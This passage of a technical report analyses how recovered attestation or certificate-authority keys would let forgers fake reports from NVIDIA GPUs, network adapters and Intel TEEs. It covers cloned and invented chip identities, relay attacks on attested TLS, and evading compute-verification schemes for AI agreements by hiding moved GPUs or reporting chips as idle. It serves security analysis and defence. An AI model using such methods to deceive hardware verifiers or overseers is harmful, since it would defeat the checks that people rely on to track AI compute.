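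Every comparison succeeds, and the customer receives a positive overall result. NVIDIA's result format also has fields for secure boot and the GPU's debugging facilities. After this attestation, these fields would show secure boot enabled and debugging disabled, as the customer would expect.

### What each key in the ConnectX-8 can change

The H100 operator in this example had the device identity key. A forger with a key lower in the chain can falsify less. The ConnectX-8 network adapter is a clear example because it uses three separate keys. Its L4 key serves as the device identity key. Below it, the L5 certificate contains the hash for the hardware and first firmware, and the L6 certificate contains the hash for the runtime firmware.

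NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* lists what a report contains. In the newest version of the format, 20 entries carry information, including hashes of firmware and configuration, version numbers, security version numbers (which count security-relevant releases) and the status of debug tokens (permissions that unlock debugging functions). NVIDIA publishes reference values that a verifier can compare with 17 of these entries. The other three are a hash of the individual adapter's hardware configuration, the minimum security versions and the detailed configuration of debug tokens. A forger can copy those three from an earlier report by the same adapter.

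Someone with the L6 key can put any value into any of the 20 entries and sign the result. For example, two bits in the debug status entry record whether somebody has applied a customer-support token since the last reset and whether it is in use now. Both bits are zero in the reference value. If the token is active, an accurate report has at least one bit set and fails the comparison, but a forger can set both bits to zero so that the entry matches.

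Firmware hashes are harder to fake with this key. Two of the entries repeat the hashes in the L5 and L6 certificates, and NVIDIA's documentation says each should match its certificate. Suppose the adapter is running an old firmware release that NVIDIA no longer approves. The L6 certificate contains the hash of that release, and the forger cannot change the certificate without invalidating the L5 key's signature. The old hash would not match the reference value, and the approved hash would not match the certificate, so a verifier that makes both comparisons will reject the report whichever hash the forger uses. A verifier that only compares the report with the reference values will accept the approved hash. Anyone who relies on these adapters should therefore find out whether the verifier checks the hashes in the certificates.

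Even a careful verifier can accept an old certificate. The adapter may have run approved firmware last month, and the forger may have saved the L5 and L6 certificates from that session and recovered the L6 key. The operator then restarts the adapter with different firmware and keeps presenting the saved certificates. They have valid signatures and approved hashes, and nothing in them records the restart. In practice, someone with the L6 key can claim only firmware that this adapter once ran, but can combine it with any settings.

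The L5 key, one level up, removes part of that limit. This design follows DICE, in which the higher key signs the lower public key together with information about the firmware, as slides from the open-source project Trusted Firmware (2022) explain. Someone with the L5 key can therefore generate a new L6 key pair on any computer and certify it with the approved runtime firmware's hash. They can't falsify the hash in the L5 certificate, because the L4 key signed it.

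Someone with the L4 key can replace both certificates, and so controls both hashes and the whole report.

| Recovered key | Settings and other entries in the report | Runtime firmware hash (L6 certificate) | Hardware and first-firmware hash (L5 certificate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L6 | Any value | Only from a genuine certificate | Only from a genuine certificate |
| L5 | Any value | Any value | Only from a genuine certificate |
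| L4 | Any value | Any value | Any value |

The L4 key lasts for the life of the adapter, and recovering it takes no more computation than recovering the L6 key because all three keys use the same curve. A forger who understands the chain therefore has little reason to attack a key lower in the chain, unless the quantum computer's owner recovered that key first.

### What a firmware update changes

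An update to the measured firmware gives an H100 a new attestation key. A forger who recovered only the old key still has a working key and a validly signed certificate for it, but the certificate contains the old firmware identifier. A verifier that requires the new version will find that this identifier does not match a report about that version. The forger also cannot calculate the new key from the old one.

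The firmware update does not invalidate the old certificate. The forger can keep using the old key to report the old firmware version until verifiers stop accepting that version, even though the GPU now runs a newer one. NVIDIA can end acceptance for everyone who checks revocation by revoking the certificates behind the old version's reference values, since the verifier checks those certificates too. According to the troubleshooting guide, a revoked status for one of them means that the driver or VBIOS is no longer usable and the user has to switch to another version.

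Firmware updates don't affect the device identity key, because its certificate contains no information about firmware that can change. After an update, the forger generates another attestation key pair and signs a certificate for it that contains the new firmware identifier. The forger can read that identifier from the certificate of any H100 that has installed the update. This takes an afternoon at most and doesn't require a quantum computer.

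Updates protect better against the weaker kind of forgery if the quantum computer is slow. IonQ's trapped-ion design would need about 87 days per attempt at a P-384 key. If an operator installed relevant firmware every three months and the customer required the latest version, a forger who succeeded at the first attempt could use each key for about four days. On a superconducting machine like the one in Google's estimate, each new key would take about an hour, so the updates would barely interrupt the forgeries.

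On the ConnectX-8, the effect of an update depends on which firmware it changes. A runtime firmware update makes the hash in an old L6 certificate out of date, but the hash in the L5 certificate is still correct, so a forger with the L5 key can certify the new runtime hash and continue forging attestations. The L5 key stops being useful only when an update changes the first piece of firmware. The L4 key still works after either kind of update.

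*Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper on proving where a protected machine is located, explains that an Intel processor derives its certification key from values that reflect its firmware's security version. A security update therefore changes the highest key that belongs to the processor, and AMD's processor key changes in the same way. Neither company's attestation chain has a counterpart to the H100's device identity key, which would remain useful to a forger through every update for the life of the chip.

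### TEE.fail and WireTap

Two research projects in 2025 tested whether verifiers accept reports signed by another party with a copy of a chip's key. The researchers obtained the keys through physical access to servers. A quantum computer would recover the same keys, so a verifier could not tell how the signer had obtained them.

The first project, WireTap, was an attack on Intel's SGX by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers obtained an attestation key, the lowest key in Intel's chain. They used it to sign false attestation reports, which Intel calls quotes. The quotes passed Intel's own verification library, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual.

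The researchers demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks that rely on SGX. In one case, they used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, which processes confidential contracts. The network then sent them its consensus seed, a secret meant only for machines with genuine protection. The researchers said that such a key lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code without protection (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

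The second project, TEE.fail, targeted a key one level higher in the signing chain. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, a general term for hardware-protected areas such as SGX enclaves and TDX virtual machines. Normally, an Intel program called the quoting enclave generates an attestation key, and a second Intel program vouches for it with the processor's certification key. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe how they obtained a certification key and used it to certify attestation keys of their own that no quoting enclave had held. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report they wanted, on any computer. A forger with an H100's device identity key would take the same step.

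One forged TDX quote contained nonsensical measurements that no real virtual machine would produce, but it passed verification at "UpToDate", the highest trust level in Intel's system. For this level, Intel's verification checks that a processor with current security updates signed the quote. The customer still has to compare the measurements with the expected values, and would have rejected this quote after doing so. A forger with a practical aim would copy the expected values, so the forged quote would pass that comparison too.

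The "UpToDate" level also depends on which machine the key came from. Intel's certificate for a processor's certification key includes the security versions that the key belongs to, and the researchers took their key from a fully updated machine. A key from a machine without the latest updates would have produced a lower status. A forger who recovers keys from certificates can avoid this by checking the versions first and choosing an up-to-date processor.

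Chuang and colleagues also examined real applications, including BuilderNet, which uses TDX to protect the software that assembles blocks of transactions for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract secret configuration data and trade ahead of users without detection. According to the Ritual developer's post, the demonstration used a non-production copy of BuilderNet.

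The result most relevant to AI chips involved dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications inside TDX virtual machines. Two applications built with dstack, one that hosts programming notebooks and one that provides a chat interface to a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any hardware protection. The researchers said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News that they could read users' data and return incorrect output "while still faking a successfully completed attestation process."

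The researchers forged only the Intel quote in this evidence and accompanied it with a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer. The GPU attestation passed every check because a real GPU had signed it, but the customer's workload was running elsewhere. Normally the attested virtual machine on the processor connects the GPU's report to the customer's workload. Gu and colleagues warn that any compromise of that virtual machine also undermines the protection of the GPU.

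TEE.fail is therefore direct evidence about Intel's verification and only indirect evidence about NVIDIA's. It shows that a system that relies on two attestations can fail when an attacker forges one of them. A quantum computer would need less computation to recover an Intel key than an H100's, because Intel's keys are on the smaller P-256 curve. An attacker with one could forge only the Intel attestation and borrow the NVIDIA report from a real GPU.

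The evidence that an NVIDIA report can be forged comes from the verification procedure. NVIDIA's verifier checks a certificate chain, a signature, a nonce and a set of hashes. Someone with the device identity key can supply all of them, and no published check tests whether the signer was a GPU.

*πCreds* (2026), a paper on privately proving facts about a person's online data, describes extracting attestation keys as practical and says that it "completely invalidates attestation guarantees." That statement is accurate for the Intel keys in these demonstrations as long as their certificates remain valid. Intel updated its revocation list in November 2025 to block quotes from what it calls the TEE.fail bot. The statement would be too strong for the lowest key of a ConnectX-8, because a verifier that reads the certificates can still rely on the firmware hashes in them, at least as a record of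 what the adapter once ran.

### False reports and altered firmware

A forger with a recovered attestation or device identity key can misstate which firmware a chip is running. The key does not help the forger make the chip run different firmware. An H100 checks NVIDIA's signature on a piece of firmware before starting it, and that check uses a different key.

Gu and colleagues reconstruct the GPU's startup sequence. The first processor to start is the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). Permanent code in the chip checks the FSP's firmware, as does a separate security controller on boards that have one. NVIDIA's driver then gives the FSP the location of the next piece of firmware, along with hashes, public keys and signatures. The FSP verifies the signature before it lets this firmware run. The new firmware then verifies and starts the GPU's main control program.

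NVIDIA keeps the private key for these signatures, and the chip needs only the public key to check them. An operator who recovered every signing key inside an H100 still could not produce a firmware image that the GPU would load.

A false report is therefore most useful for hiding something the chip already permits. An operator might load an old release with a genuine NVIDIA signature and a known flaw, but report the current release. Chips can limit this by refusing releases below a minimum security version, which is one of the values in a ConnectX-8 report. The operator can also change the GPU's mode, because the setting that turns confidential computing on or off takes effect at the next reset.

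Confidential computing mode protects privacy by greatly limiting what the host machine can read from the GPU. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that tried to read about 4.2 million locations in the H100's control registers from the host. About 333,000 locations (7.94 percent) returned a nonzero value with the mode off, compared with 1,042 with it on. When the mode is on, the GPU also blocks the host from accessing the part of GPU memory that holds the customer's data.

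An operator who left the protection off would need more than a forged report, however. The driver in the customer's virtual machine expects to open an encrypted session with the GPU, which an unprotected GPU would not do. The operator would have to put software between the driver and the GPU to conduct the session in the GPU's place, which would give that software access to the customer's data. A false claim about an old firmware release needs less additional work, because the GPU can still run in its protected mode.

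Running altered firmware requires either a way around the signature check or NVIDIA's private firmware-signing key. A flaw in an old signed release might allow the check to be bypassed, and a false report would then conceal both the old release and the altered code. If NVIDIA signs firmware with RSA or elliptic curves, a quantum computer could also recover the signing key, because the driver handles the public keys at every start. This would require a separate computation from the one that recovers a chip's identity key.

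An attacker with only the firmware-signing key could make a GPU accept altered firmware, but the GPU would also measure it. Ordinary attestation would then expose the change because the reported hashes would not match the reference values. An attacker who also had that GPU's device identity key could run the altered firmware and sign a report containing the approved hashes.

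## Emulated chips and cloned identities

The operator who uses a laptop to sign false reports for an H100 has the GPU in the same building, but the forgery doesn't use it. The laptop would produce the same reports if the GPU were in another country or had been scrapped. Software that answers attestation requests this way is called an emulated chip. A cloned identity is a real chip's identity that a second device or program also uses.

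The recovered key, the certificates and the approved hashes fit in well under a megabyte, so a forger can copy them to any number of machines. The copies do not interfere with one another, because each verifier sends its own nonce and nothing in the procedure links one report to the next. The reports also do not show where the machine is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which proposes recognizing GPUs by their memory timing, makes this point about NVIDIA's signed measurements. A forger can therefore use one identity to answer from Ohio and Singapore in the same minute, and each verifier receives an ordinary, valid report.

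### Where the real chip is

If the real chip is present, the verifier identifies it correctly but accepts false information about its condition. This benefits the host's operator, who can use the false report to hide an old firmware release or a disabled protection.

The real chip may instead be elsewhere while a clone answers for it. Suppose a company has declared 1,000 GPUs at one site and secretly moves 100 of them. Clones of the 100 keep answering from the declared site, so the verifier believes all 1,000 are still there, and the company can use 100 GPUs without declaring it. The moved GPUs still have their keys and can attest to other customers at the new site. The company would first have to recover 100 keys, which would take about four days at one hour per P-384 key, or at least 24 years at 87 days per attempt.

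An attacker can clone a chip's identity without owning the chip. An outsider could rent a cloud provider's GPU for an hour, save its certificates, recover the key and later answer attestation requests as that GPU from a server that has no GPU. If the outsider redirected customers' connections to that server, those customers would believe that the provider's GPU had received their data. The outsider would get the data, and the provider might have to explain a theft that didn't happen on its GPU.

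Finally, the chip may no longer exist. A company that has borrowed money against its GPUs, or that collects a subsidy for installed capacity, could keep reporting GPUs that have burned out. This is harder to detect than cloning a working chip, because the original will never attest from somewhere else. The forger can recover the key even years after the chip is destroyed, provided somebody kept its certificate from an earlier attestation.

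### Cloning compared with relaying

An attacker can sometimes get a false attestation accepted without recovering any key. In a relay, the attacker forwards the verifier's request to a genuine chip elsewhere and presents that chip's report as its own. Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, distinguishes this from a replay, in which the attacker reuses an old report from the same machine. A fresh nonce stops a replay but not a relay, because the genuine chip signs whatever nonce it receives.

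*Proof of Cloud* describes a partial relay that is harder to notice. The attacker runs the customer's protected virtual machine on a computer they physically control and forwards only TPM requests to an honest machine in a reputable data center. The virtual machine's report and the TPM's report are both genuine, but they come from different computers. *TEE.fail* similarly combined a forged Intel quote with a real GPU's report.

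A relay works only while the genuine chip is switched on and reachable. The chip must also be in an approved state, because its report describes its actual firmware and settings. Once the forger has the key, a clone works without the genuine chip.

| | Relay to a genuine chip | Clone with a recovered key |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A genuine chip that will answer | The chip's certificate and a quantum computer |
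| State of the genuine chip | Running and reachable at each request | Irrelevant |
| Measurements in the report | True of the genuine chip | Whatever the forger writes |
| Response time | Includes the trip to the genuine chip | Depends on where the clone runs |
| Report tied to the customer's session | Fails if the tie is complete | Passes |

The difference in response time matters when a verifier wants to know where a chip is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses chips that prove their location by responding to servers around the world, which measure the delay. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds must come from within 500 kilometers. A relay to a chip 8,000 kilometers away would add 80 milliseconds, so the servers would detect it. A clone on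 a server at the claimed site replies on time wherever the real chip is. Because the measurement locates a holder of the private key, Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the method's main security problem.

### A session with an impostor

The customer uses attestation only to decide whether to go ahead. Model weights and data are then sent encrypted with session keys, so the customer's privacy depends on who else has those keys.

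On an H100, NVIDIA's driver runs inside the customer's protected virtual machine and negotiates the master secret behind these keys while the GPU is starting up. Once attestation succeeds, the customer can switch the GPU to its READY state and begin sending it work.

Such agreements commonly use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which can run on the same kind of elliptic curve as the signatures. Each side picks a secret number, sends that multiple of the starting point *G*, and multiplies the point it receives by its own number. Suppose the two sides use the toy curve *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2 modulo 17. The driver picks 2 and sends 2*G* = (6, 3), while the GPU picks 3 and sends 3*G* = (10, 6). The driver then doubles (10, 6) and the GPU triples (6, 3), so both get 6*G* = (16, 13), from which they derive the master secret. On a full-sized curve, an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer cannot compute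 the shared point from the two transmitted points.

The driver cannot tell from the arithmetic who picked the 3, so SPDM, the protocol that the driver and GPU use, has the device sign the exchange with the private key behind its certificate. An impostor with a recovered key can pick a 3 itself, sign the exchange and also arrive at (16, 13). The driver then encrypts the customer's weights with keys that the impostor also has, and places the encrypted data in a staging buffer, a region of memory outside the virtual machine's protection that the host can read. Normally the host can read only ciphertext there, but now it can decrypt the weights.

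A relay without the key can forward the real GPU's point and signature, but it can't decrypt the ciphertext it carries because it doesn't have the GPU's secret number. If it substitutes its own point, the signature no longer verifies.

The customer's virtual machine can run on a genuine AMD or Intel processor, pass attestation without a forged report, and still send the weights to a fake GPU, because any data the GPU processes has to leave the processor's protection.

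Sustaining the deception takes more work than passing the attestation. The driver also sends commands for the GPU to carry out, and Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command in just one of the channels between the two. Software that answered only the attestation requests would fail as soon as the driver sent any other request. That failure might not matter to an attacker who wanted only the weights, if the customer had already sent them.

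The deception lasts longer if the impostor has a real GPU behind it. The impostor decrypts the customer's data, keeps a copy and passes the work to the GPU in a second session, so the customer gets correct results. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same outcome for services reached over a network and calls it an endpoint-substitution relay. The client accepts the attacker's endpoint and sends it data the attacker can read, while the legitimate service behind it keeps everything working normally.

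### Tying the report to the session

Customers usually reach a protected service through TLS, the protocol that secures websites. Ordinary TLS checks that the server has a certificate for its name. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, which identifies the software the server runs. The report is useful only if it comes from the machine at the other end of the connection. Several research groups have examined whether existing designs ensure this.

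In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) analyzed RA-TLS, from Intel, and TLS-a, proposed at the IETF. Both send the attestation report where TLS normally sends the server's certificate. The client therefore learns what the server runs but not whose server it is, so an attacker can redirect the connection to any machine that runs the same software in protected hardware. An attacker who has compromised one such machine could use it against every attested TLS connection.

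Sardar calls this a diversion attack. It works with any machine's attestation key when the report lacks a unique hardware identifier. A client that checks for the right identifier will reject a report signed with another machine's key, but it has to get that identifier from a trustworthy source, and participants in the IETF's discussions have asked how it would do that. This check is a serious obstacle for a thief, who is limited to the machines within reach, but less of one for someone with a quantum computer, who can look up the certificate of the machine the client expects and recover that machine's key.

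Relay attacks work even when no attestation key has leaked. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) examined designs that attest during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. Each design puts some value from the connection into the signed report. They tested seven choices: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, a value that both sides derive early in the handshake, the server's public key, and three combinations of these. They used ProVerif, a tool for formally analyzing security protocols, to prove that all seven are vulnerable to relay attacks.

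The attack on the TLS nonce is the simplest:

1. The client opens a connection to the attacker and sends its nonce.
2. The attacker forwards the nonce to a genuine machine.
3. The genuine machine includes the nonce in a report and signs it.
4. The attacker returns the report to the client over the original connection.

The nonce matches, so the client accepts, but its session keys are shared with the attacker.

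Putting the server's public key in the report looks stronger, because the server must also prove that it holds the matching private key. This private key belongs to the connection software and is separate from the attestation key. If it leaks, or if someone else supplied it to the machine, an attacker who has it can obtain a genuine report that contains the public key and complete the handshake with the private key. A quantum computer could allow the same attack if the server used one elliptic-curve key for longer than the computer takes to recover it.

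No combination was enough because the report is sent before the server's final handshake message. The keys that encrypt the client's actual data depend on every handshake message through that one, so the report cannot contain a value computed from all of those messages. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet conclude that attestation during the handshake can tie a report at most to the keys that protect the handshake.

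The flaw's March 2026 entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities rates its severity 7.5 out of 10, the same as Heartbleed, a well-known TLS software flaw. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its vulnerable implementation in July, and that the company Privasys switched to a different method in September. According to the paper's analysis, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI were still vulnerable that month. Meta had replaced the TLS nonce alone with an attestation nonce combined with the server's public key, but that design is also among the seven.

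They recommend attesting after the handshake. Both sides then compute a value from the finished session, and the server includes it in the report. A relay has one session with the client and another with the genuine machine. The two sessions produce different values, so the client can see that the report belongs to another connection. Sardar knew of no attacks on this method in July 2026, though the formal proof of its security was still in progress.

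Other designs use different checks to detect the mismatch. Gu, Chen and colleagues propose TLSLatch to counter endpoint substitution. It attests that the server's temporary session key originated inside the protected virtual machine, and holds back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), two protected programs on the same machine each derive a secret key specific to that machine. One program encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other decrypts it. If an attacker has relayed the request to a different machine, the derived keys differ and decryption fails.

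These methods depend on the attacker being unable to sign a new report, but a forger with the attestation key can sign one instead of borrowing one. The forger completes the session with the client, computes the required value from that session as a legitimate server would, writes it into a report and signs the report. There is only one session, so the client finds no mismatch. PRA-TLS's derived keys come from secrets that key recovery does not reveal, but a forger who emulates the entire machine controls both programs and can give them the same key.

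*Proof of Cloud* adds a second signer by tying a virtual machine's report to one from the data center's TPM. The design compares startup measurements that appear in both reports. On machines rented without the provider's software, it also places a hash of the TPM's public attestation key in the virtual machine's report. The paper includes a formal proof that this defeats relays and mixed evidence, under the explicit assumption that the attacker cannot forge hardware signatures. Someone who recovered both the processor's key and the TPM's could sign matching reports, but needing both keys would still make forgery harder.

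### What an emulated chip cannot deliver

A recovered key gives the forger a chip's identity but not its hardware, and the difference shows when a customer runs a large model. An H100 of the type that Gu and colleagues tested has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read about 3.35 terabytes from it per second, compared with about 0.1 terabytes per second for a typical desktop computer. A language model with 70 gigabytes of weights has to read nearly all of them for each word fragment it generates for a single user, so the H100 can produce at most about 48 fragments per second and the desktop between one and two. Training needs far more arithmetic, which would widen the gap.

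Memory capacity is easier to imitate for one chip than for many. A server with enough ordinary memory can hold the same 80 gigabytes as an H100, though it is slower. An operator who claims 1,000 H100s could fit all their identities on a memory stick, but would need 80 terabytes of memory if customers filled every chip.

An emulator can answer attestation requests for a missing chip, but it can't put a physical chip in the empty slot. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to ensure that none leave.

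The forger can make up for the emulator's lack of speed by having other GPUs do the computation. Checking the answers would not expose the substitution. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* notes that repeating parts of a computation to check it does not establish which physical chip performed it. Speed is not conclusive either, since a faster GPU can pass for a slower one. *SAGE* (2022), an earlier software method for attesting GPUs, has to assume that the verifier knows the GPU's exact model and clock speed, and that the test runs on the fastest GPU in the machine.

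The forger cannot create computing capacity. If eight cloned identities share one real GPU, a single active customer gets full speed, but eight busy customers each get about an eighth of that speed. The fraud works as long as most of the customers are idle.

| Use of attestation | Emulator on an ordinary server | Emulator with another GPU behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in an inventory | Defeated | Defeated |
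| Identifying a particular unit | Defeated | Defeated |
| Confirming a claimed location | Defeated if the server is there | Defeated if the server is there |
| Keeping weights and data private | Defeated, but the service soon fails | Defeated while the service works normally |
| Delivering the promised computation | Cannot sustain it | Delivers only what the other GPU can do |

Inventory, identity and location are the easiest claims to forge because a signature is enough to verify them. A verifier who also tracks workloads is harder to deceive. Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme in which a data center records what its chips do, and a verifier re-runs part of the declared work elsewhere to check the record. If a clone's record includes a training run, some real hardware must have produced the results. The easiest false entry is therefore that the chip was idle, which requires no computed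 results and leaves the real chip free for undeclared work.

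## Forgery with a certificate authority's key

A forger with the private key of a certificate authority (CA) can create new chip identities, whereas having just one chip's key limits the forger to faking that chip's attestations. Only the CA's signature distinguishes a genuine chip's certificate from one that anybody could write, and a forger with the CA's key can put that signature on any certificate.

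### Invented chips and second certificates

A forger who has recovered the key of one of NVIDIA's provisioning CAs, the authorities that certify individual chips, can invent a chip identity. The forger generates a key pair on a laptop, makes up the details of a chip, puts them in a device identity certificate with the new public key, and signs the certificate with the CA's key. The forger already has the new private key and can use it to certify an attestation key and sign reports. The forgery then continues as it would with a cloned identity.

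Once someone has the certificate authority's key, a laptop can produce thousands of identities in minutes, so a company could claim 10,000 GPUs it never bought without finding real ones to copy. Invented identities can also disguise real hardware. If NVIDIA has revoked a stolen GPU's certificate, the thief can use software to intercept attestation requests to the GPU and answer them under a new identity with no history.

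The forger can also issue a second certificate for an existing chip. Every certificate has a serial number assigned by the CA, and some also contain an identifier for the chip. The forger copies both from the genuine certificate, along with the names and dates, and changes only the public key, the short identifier computed from that key, and the signature. The second certificate is also valid, and the forger has the matching private key, so the forger can answer in the chip's name without having recovered the chip's own key. A verifier that checks only the chip's identifier will accept either certificate, but a verifier with a record of the chip's public key can tell them apart.

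The forger also chooses the certificate's dates, and the certificate contains no independent evidence of when it was signed. Someone with the key of a CA that closed in 2024 could sign a certificate in 2035 that appears to date from 2023.

### The HDCP master key, 2010

Something similar happened to HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection), which encrypts video on the cable between a disc player and a television and checks that both are licensed products. According to Silicon UK, reports appeared on September 14, 2010, that somebody had posted HDCP's secret master key online, and Intel confirmed two days later that the key was real.

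*Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that a central authority calculates each HDCP device's private key from the device's public key and a master key. HDCP doesn't rely on signed certificates to create these keys. For example, suppose the master key is a table with the rows (2, 5, 1), (5, 3, 4) and (1, 4, 6), which reads the same across as down. A device's public key identifies two rows, and its private key is the sum of those rows. A player with rows 1 and 2 gets (7, 8, 5), and a television with rows 2 and 3 gets (6, 7, 10).

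To agree on a secret, each device adds the entries of its own private key at the positions listed in the other device's public key. The player adds its second and third entries, 8 + 5 = 13, and the television adds its first and second, 6 + 7 = 13.

Anyone who has the table can invent a device with rows 1 and 3, whose private key is (3, 9, 7). When it connects to the player, it calculates 3 + 9 = 12 and the player calculates 7 + 5 = 12. The player therefore accepts a device that no licensed company made. Someone with all three private keys can also work out the table. Adding the player's key to the invented device's and subtracting the television's gives (4, 10, 2), which is twice the first row. According to Princeton CITP, Crosby and colleagues explained in 2001 how to reconstruct the real master key from a modest number of devices' keys.

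TechSpot reports that Intel said it could use the posted key to generate device keys that worked with HDCP. Intel still expected several hundred licensees to keep using the system, and pointed to legal remedies against anyone who sold a device that exploited the leak. Princeton CITP considered HDCP's security finished but expected little to change for consumers.

An eavesdropper with HDCP's master key could calculate the private keys of genuine devices and decrypt their traffic. A CA's key is less powerful in this respect, because it does not reveal the private keys of the chips it has certified. But attestation is easier to attack in that a forger needs only software, whereas Intel argued that anyone who wanted to use HDCP device keys would have to build them into hardware.

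### What each authority can sign

The H100's certificate chain has three authorities above the chip. Each can sign certificates for the level below, so a forger with an authority's key can create all the keys and certificates below it.

| Recovered key | What the forger can create | Genuine chips under the same key |
|---|---|---|
| Provisioning CA | Certificates for invented chips, and second certificates for real ones | The chips that this CA certified |
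| Model CA | New provisioning CAs, and any chips below them | Every chip of that model |
| Root CA | New model CAs, and everything below them | Every chip in every model's chain under that root |

A forger with the root key could certify a made-up chip model, but NVIDIA publishes no reference values for a chip it doesn't sell. Imitating a real model and copying its approved hashes would be simpler.

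A certificate can limit what its key may sign. A flag sets whether the key may sign other certificates, and a path length sets how many further levels of CA may come below it. The H100's device identity key signs the attestation certificate, so under the usual rules it counts as a CA too. The tightest path lengths that still allow the genuine chain are therefore 3 for the root, 2 for the model CA, 1 for the provisioning CA and 0 for the device identity key.

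The limit of 0 prevents someone with one chip's key from certifying other chips. Anyone with the five certificates can read their limits, but the limits have no effect unless the verifier enforces them. They offer little protection against a recovered provisioning CA key. A forger with that key cannot add another level of authorities, but doesn't need to, because an invented chip takes the same place in the chain as a genuine one.

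If a manufacturer discovers a forgery and withdraws trust from the key, every genuine chip under that key is affected. For the security chips in its switch trays, NVIDIA runs several provisioning CAs at each manufacturing facility. If a factory divided 400,000 chips equally among four CAs, withdrawing trust from one CA's key would affect 100,000 chips. Intel's and AMD's chains have a single intermediate level, which certifies processors directly, so one recovered intermediate key would give an attacker the powers that NVIDIA divides between its model and provisioning CAs.

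Owners can't always replace the manufacturer's certificates with their own. Some NVIDIA equipment has an external root of trust, a separate security chip that attests for itself. According to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)*, all of these chips have certificates that chain to an NVIDIA root, and NVIDIA does not support attestation certificates from anyone else.

### Why a stored root certificate is not enough

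The verifier's stored copy of the root certificate stops a forger who makes up a root, but not one who has recovered the real root's private key. The earlier example with small RSA numbers shows the difference.

Suppose the stored root has the public key *n* = 3233, *e* = 17, and the hash of a forged model certificate is 948. A forger without the root's private key creates a substitute root with *n* = 2773, *e* = 17 and the private key 157. Signing 948 with this key gives 920. The signature matches the substitute root, but not the stored one:

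920^17 mod 2773 = 948

920^17 mod 3233 = 1622

The verifier uses the stored root, gets 1622 instead of 948, and rejects the certificate.

A forger who has factored 3233 knows the real root's private key, 2753. Signing the same hash with that key gives 2981, and the verifier's calculation now succeeds:

2981^17 mod 3233 = 948

Storing the root prevents anyone from changing the public key that the verifier uses. A forger with the recovered key does not need to change it, because the forged signature is valid under the genuine public key.

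### What "good" means

In the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the standard for revocation checks, a "good" answer means at a minimum that no unexpired certificate with the requested serial number is revoked. It does not necessarily mean that the CA ever issued a certificate with that number (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013, *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol*).

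An OCSP request contains the certificate's serial number and hashes of the issuer's name and public key. It doesn't contain the chip's public key or a hash of the whole certificate, so the service cannot distinguish a genuine certificate from a forged one with the same issuer and serial number.

If the CA never issued that serial number, the answer depends on how the operator has set up the service:

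- It may answer "good", because it has no revocation on record for that number.
- It may answer "revoked", which the 2013 standard allows but does not require. The answer must then give January 1, 1970 as the revocation date and "certificate hold" as the reason.
- It may answer "unknown", although this usually means that the service does not recognize the issuer.
- It may return an error. Ito, Wilson and colleagues, in *The Lightweight Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Profile for High-Volume Environments*, require an unsigned "unauthorized" error from services that have no access to authoritative records for the certificate.

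Santesson and colleagues made "revoked" optional partly because a service may not know which numbers the CA has assigned. Some services also sign their answers in advance, so they can't prepare one for every possible number.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* does not specify how the service responds to a serial number that NVIDIA never issued. It classes a certificate with an unknown status as invalid, but has a separate warning for certificates revoked with the "hold" reason, which the standard requires for numbers the CA never issued. Anyone who relies on this check should find out whether a certificate on hold makes attestation fail or only adds a warning.

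| Service's answer for a number the CA never issued | Forged certificate with a new serial number | Forged certificate with a genuine, unrevoked serial number |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | Passes | Passes |
| "Revoked" | Fails, unless the verifier accepts certificates on hold | Passes |
| "Unknown" | Fails under NVIDIA's rules | Passes |
| Unsigned error | Depends on how the verifier treats errors | Passes |

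A forged certificate with a genuine serial number passes in every row because the service looks up the real certificate and reports its status. A certificate for an invented chip can also pass by copying a real certificate's serial number, unless the verifier treats that number as the chip's identity.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, electronic signatures and government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of an investigation by the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs a break-in there. An intruder entered DigiNotar's network on June 17, 2011, reached the part that contained the certificate authority (CA) servers on July 1 and issued the first false certificate on July 10. The investigators identified 531 false certificates, with names that included Google, Skype and the CIA. DigiNotar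 kept the CAs' private keys in a secure hardware module, but the intruder did not need copies of them because the compromised servers could use the module whenever a key was active.

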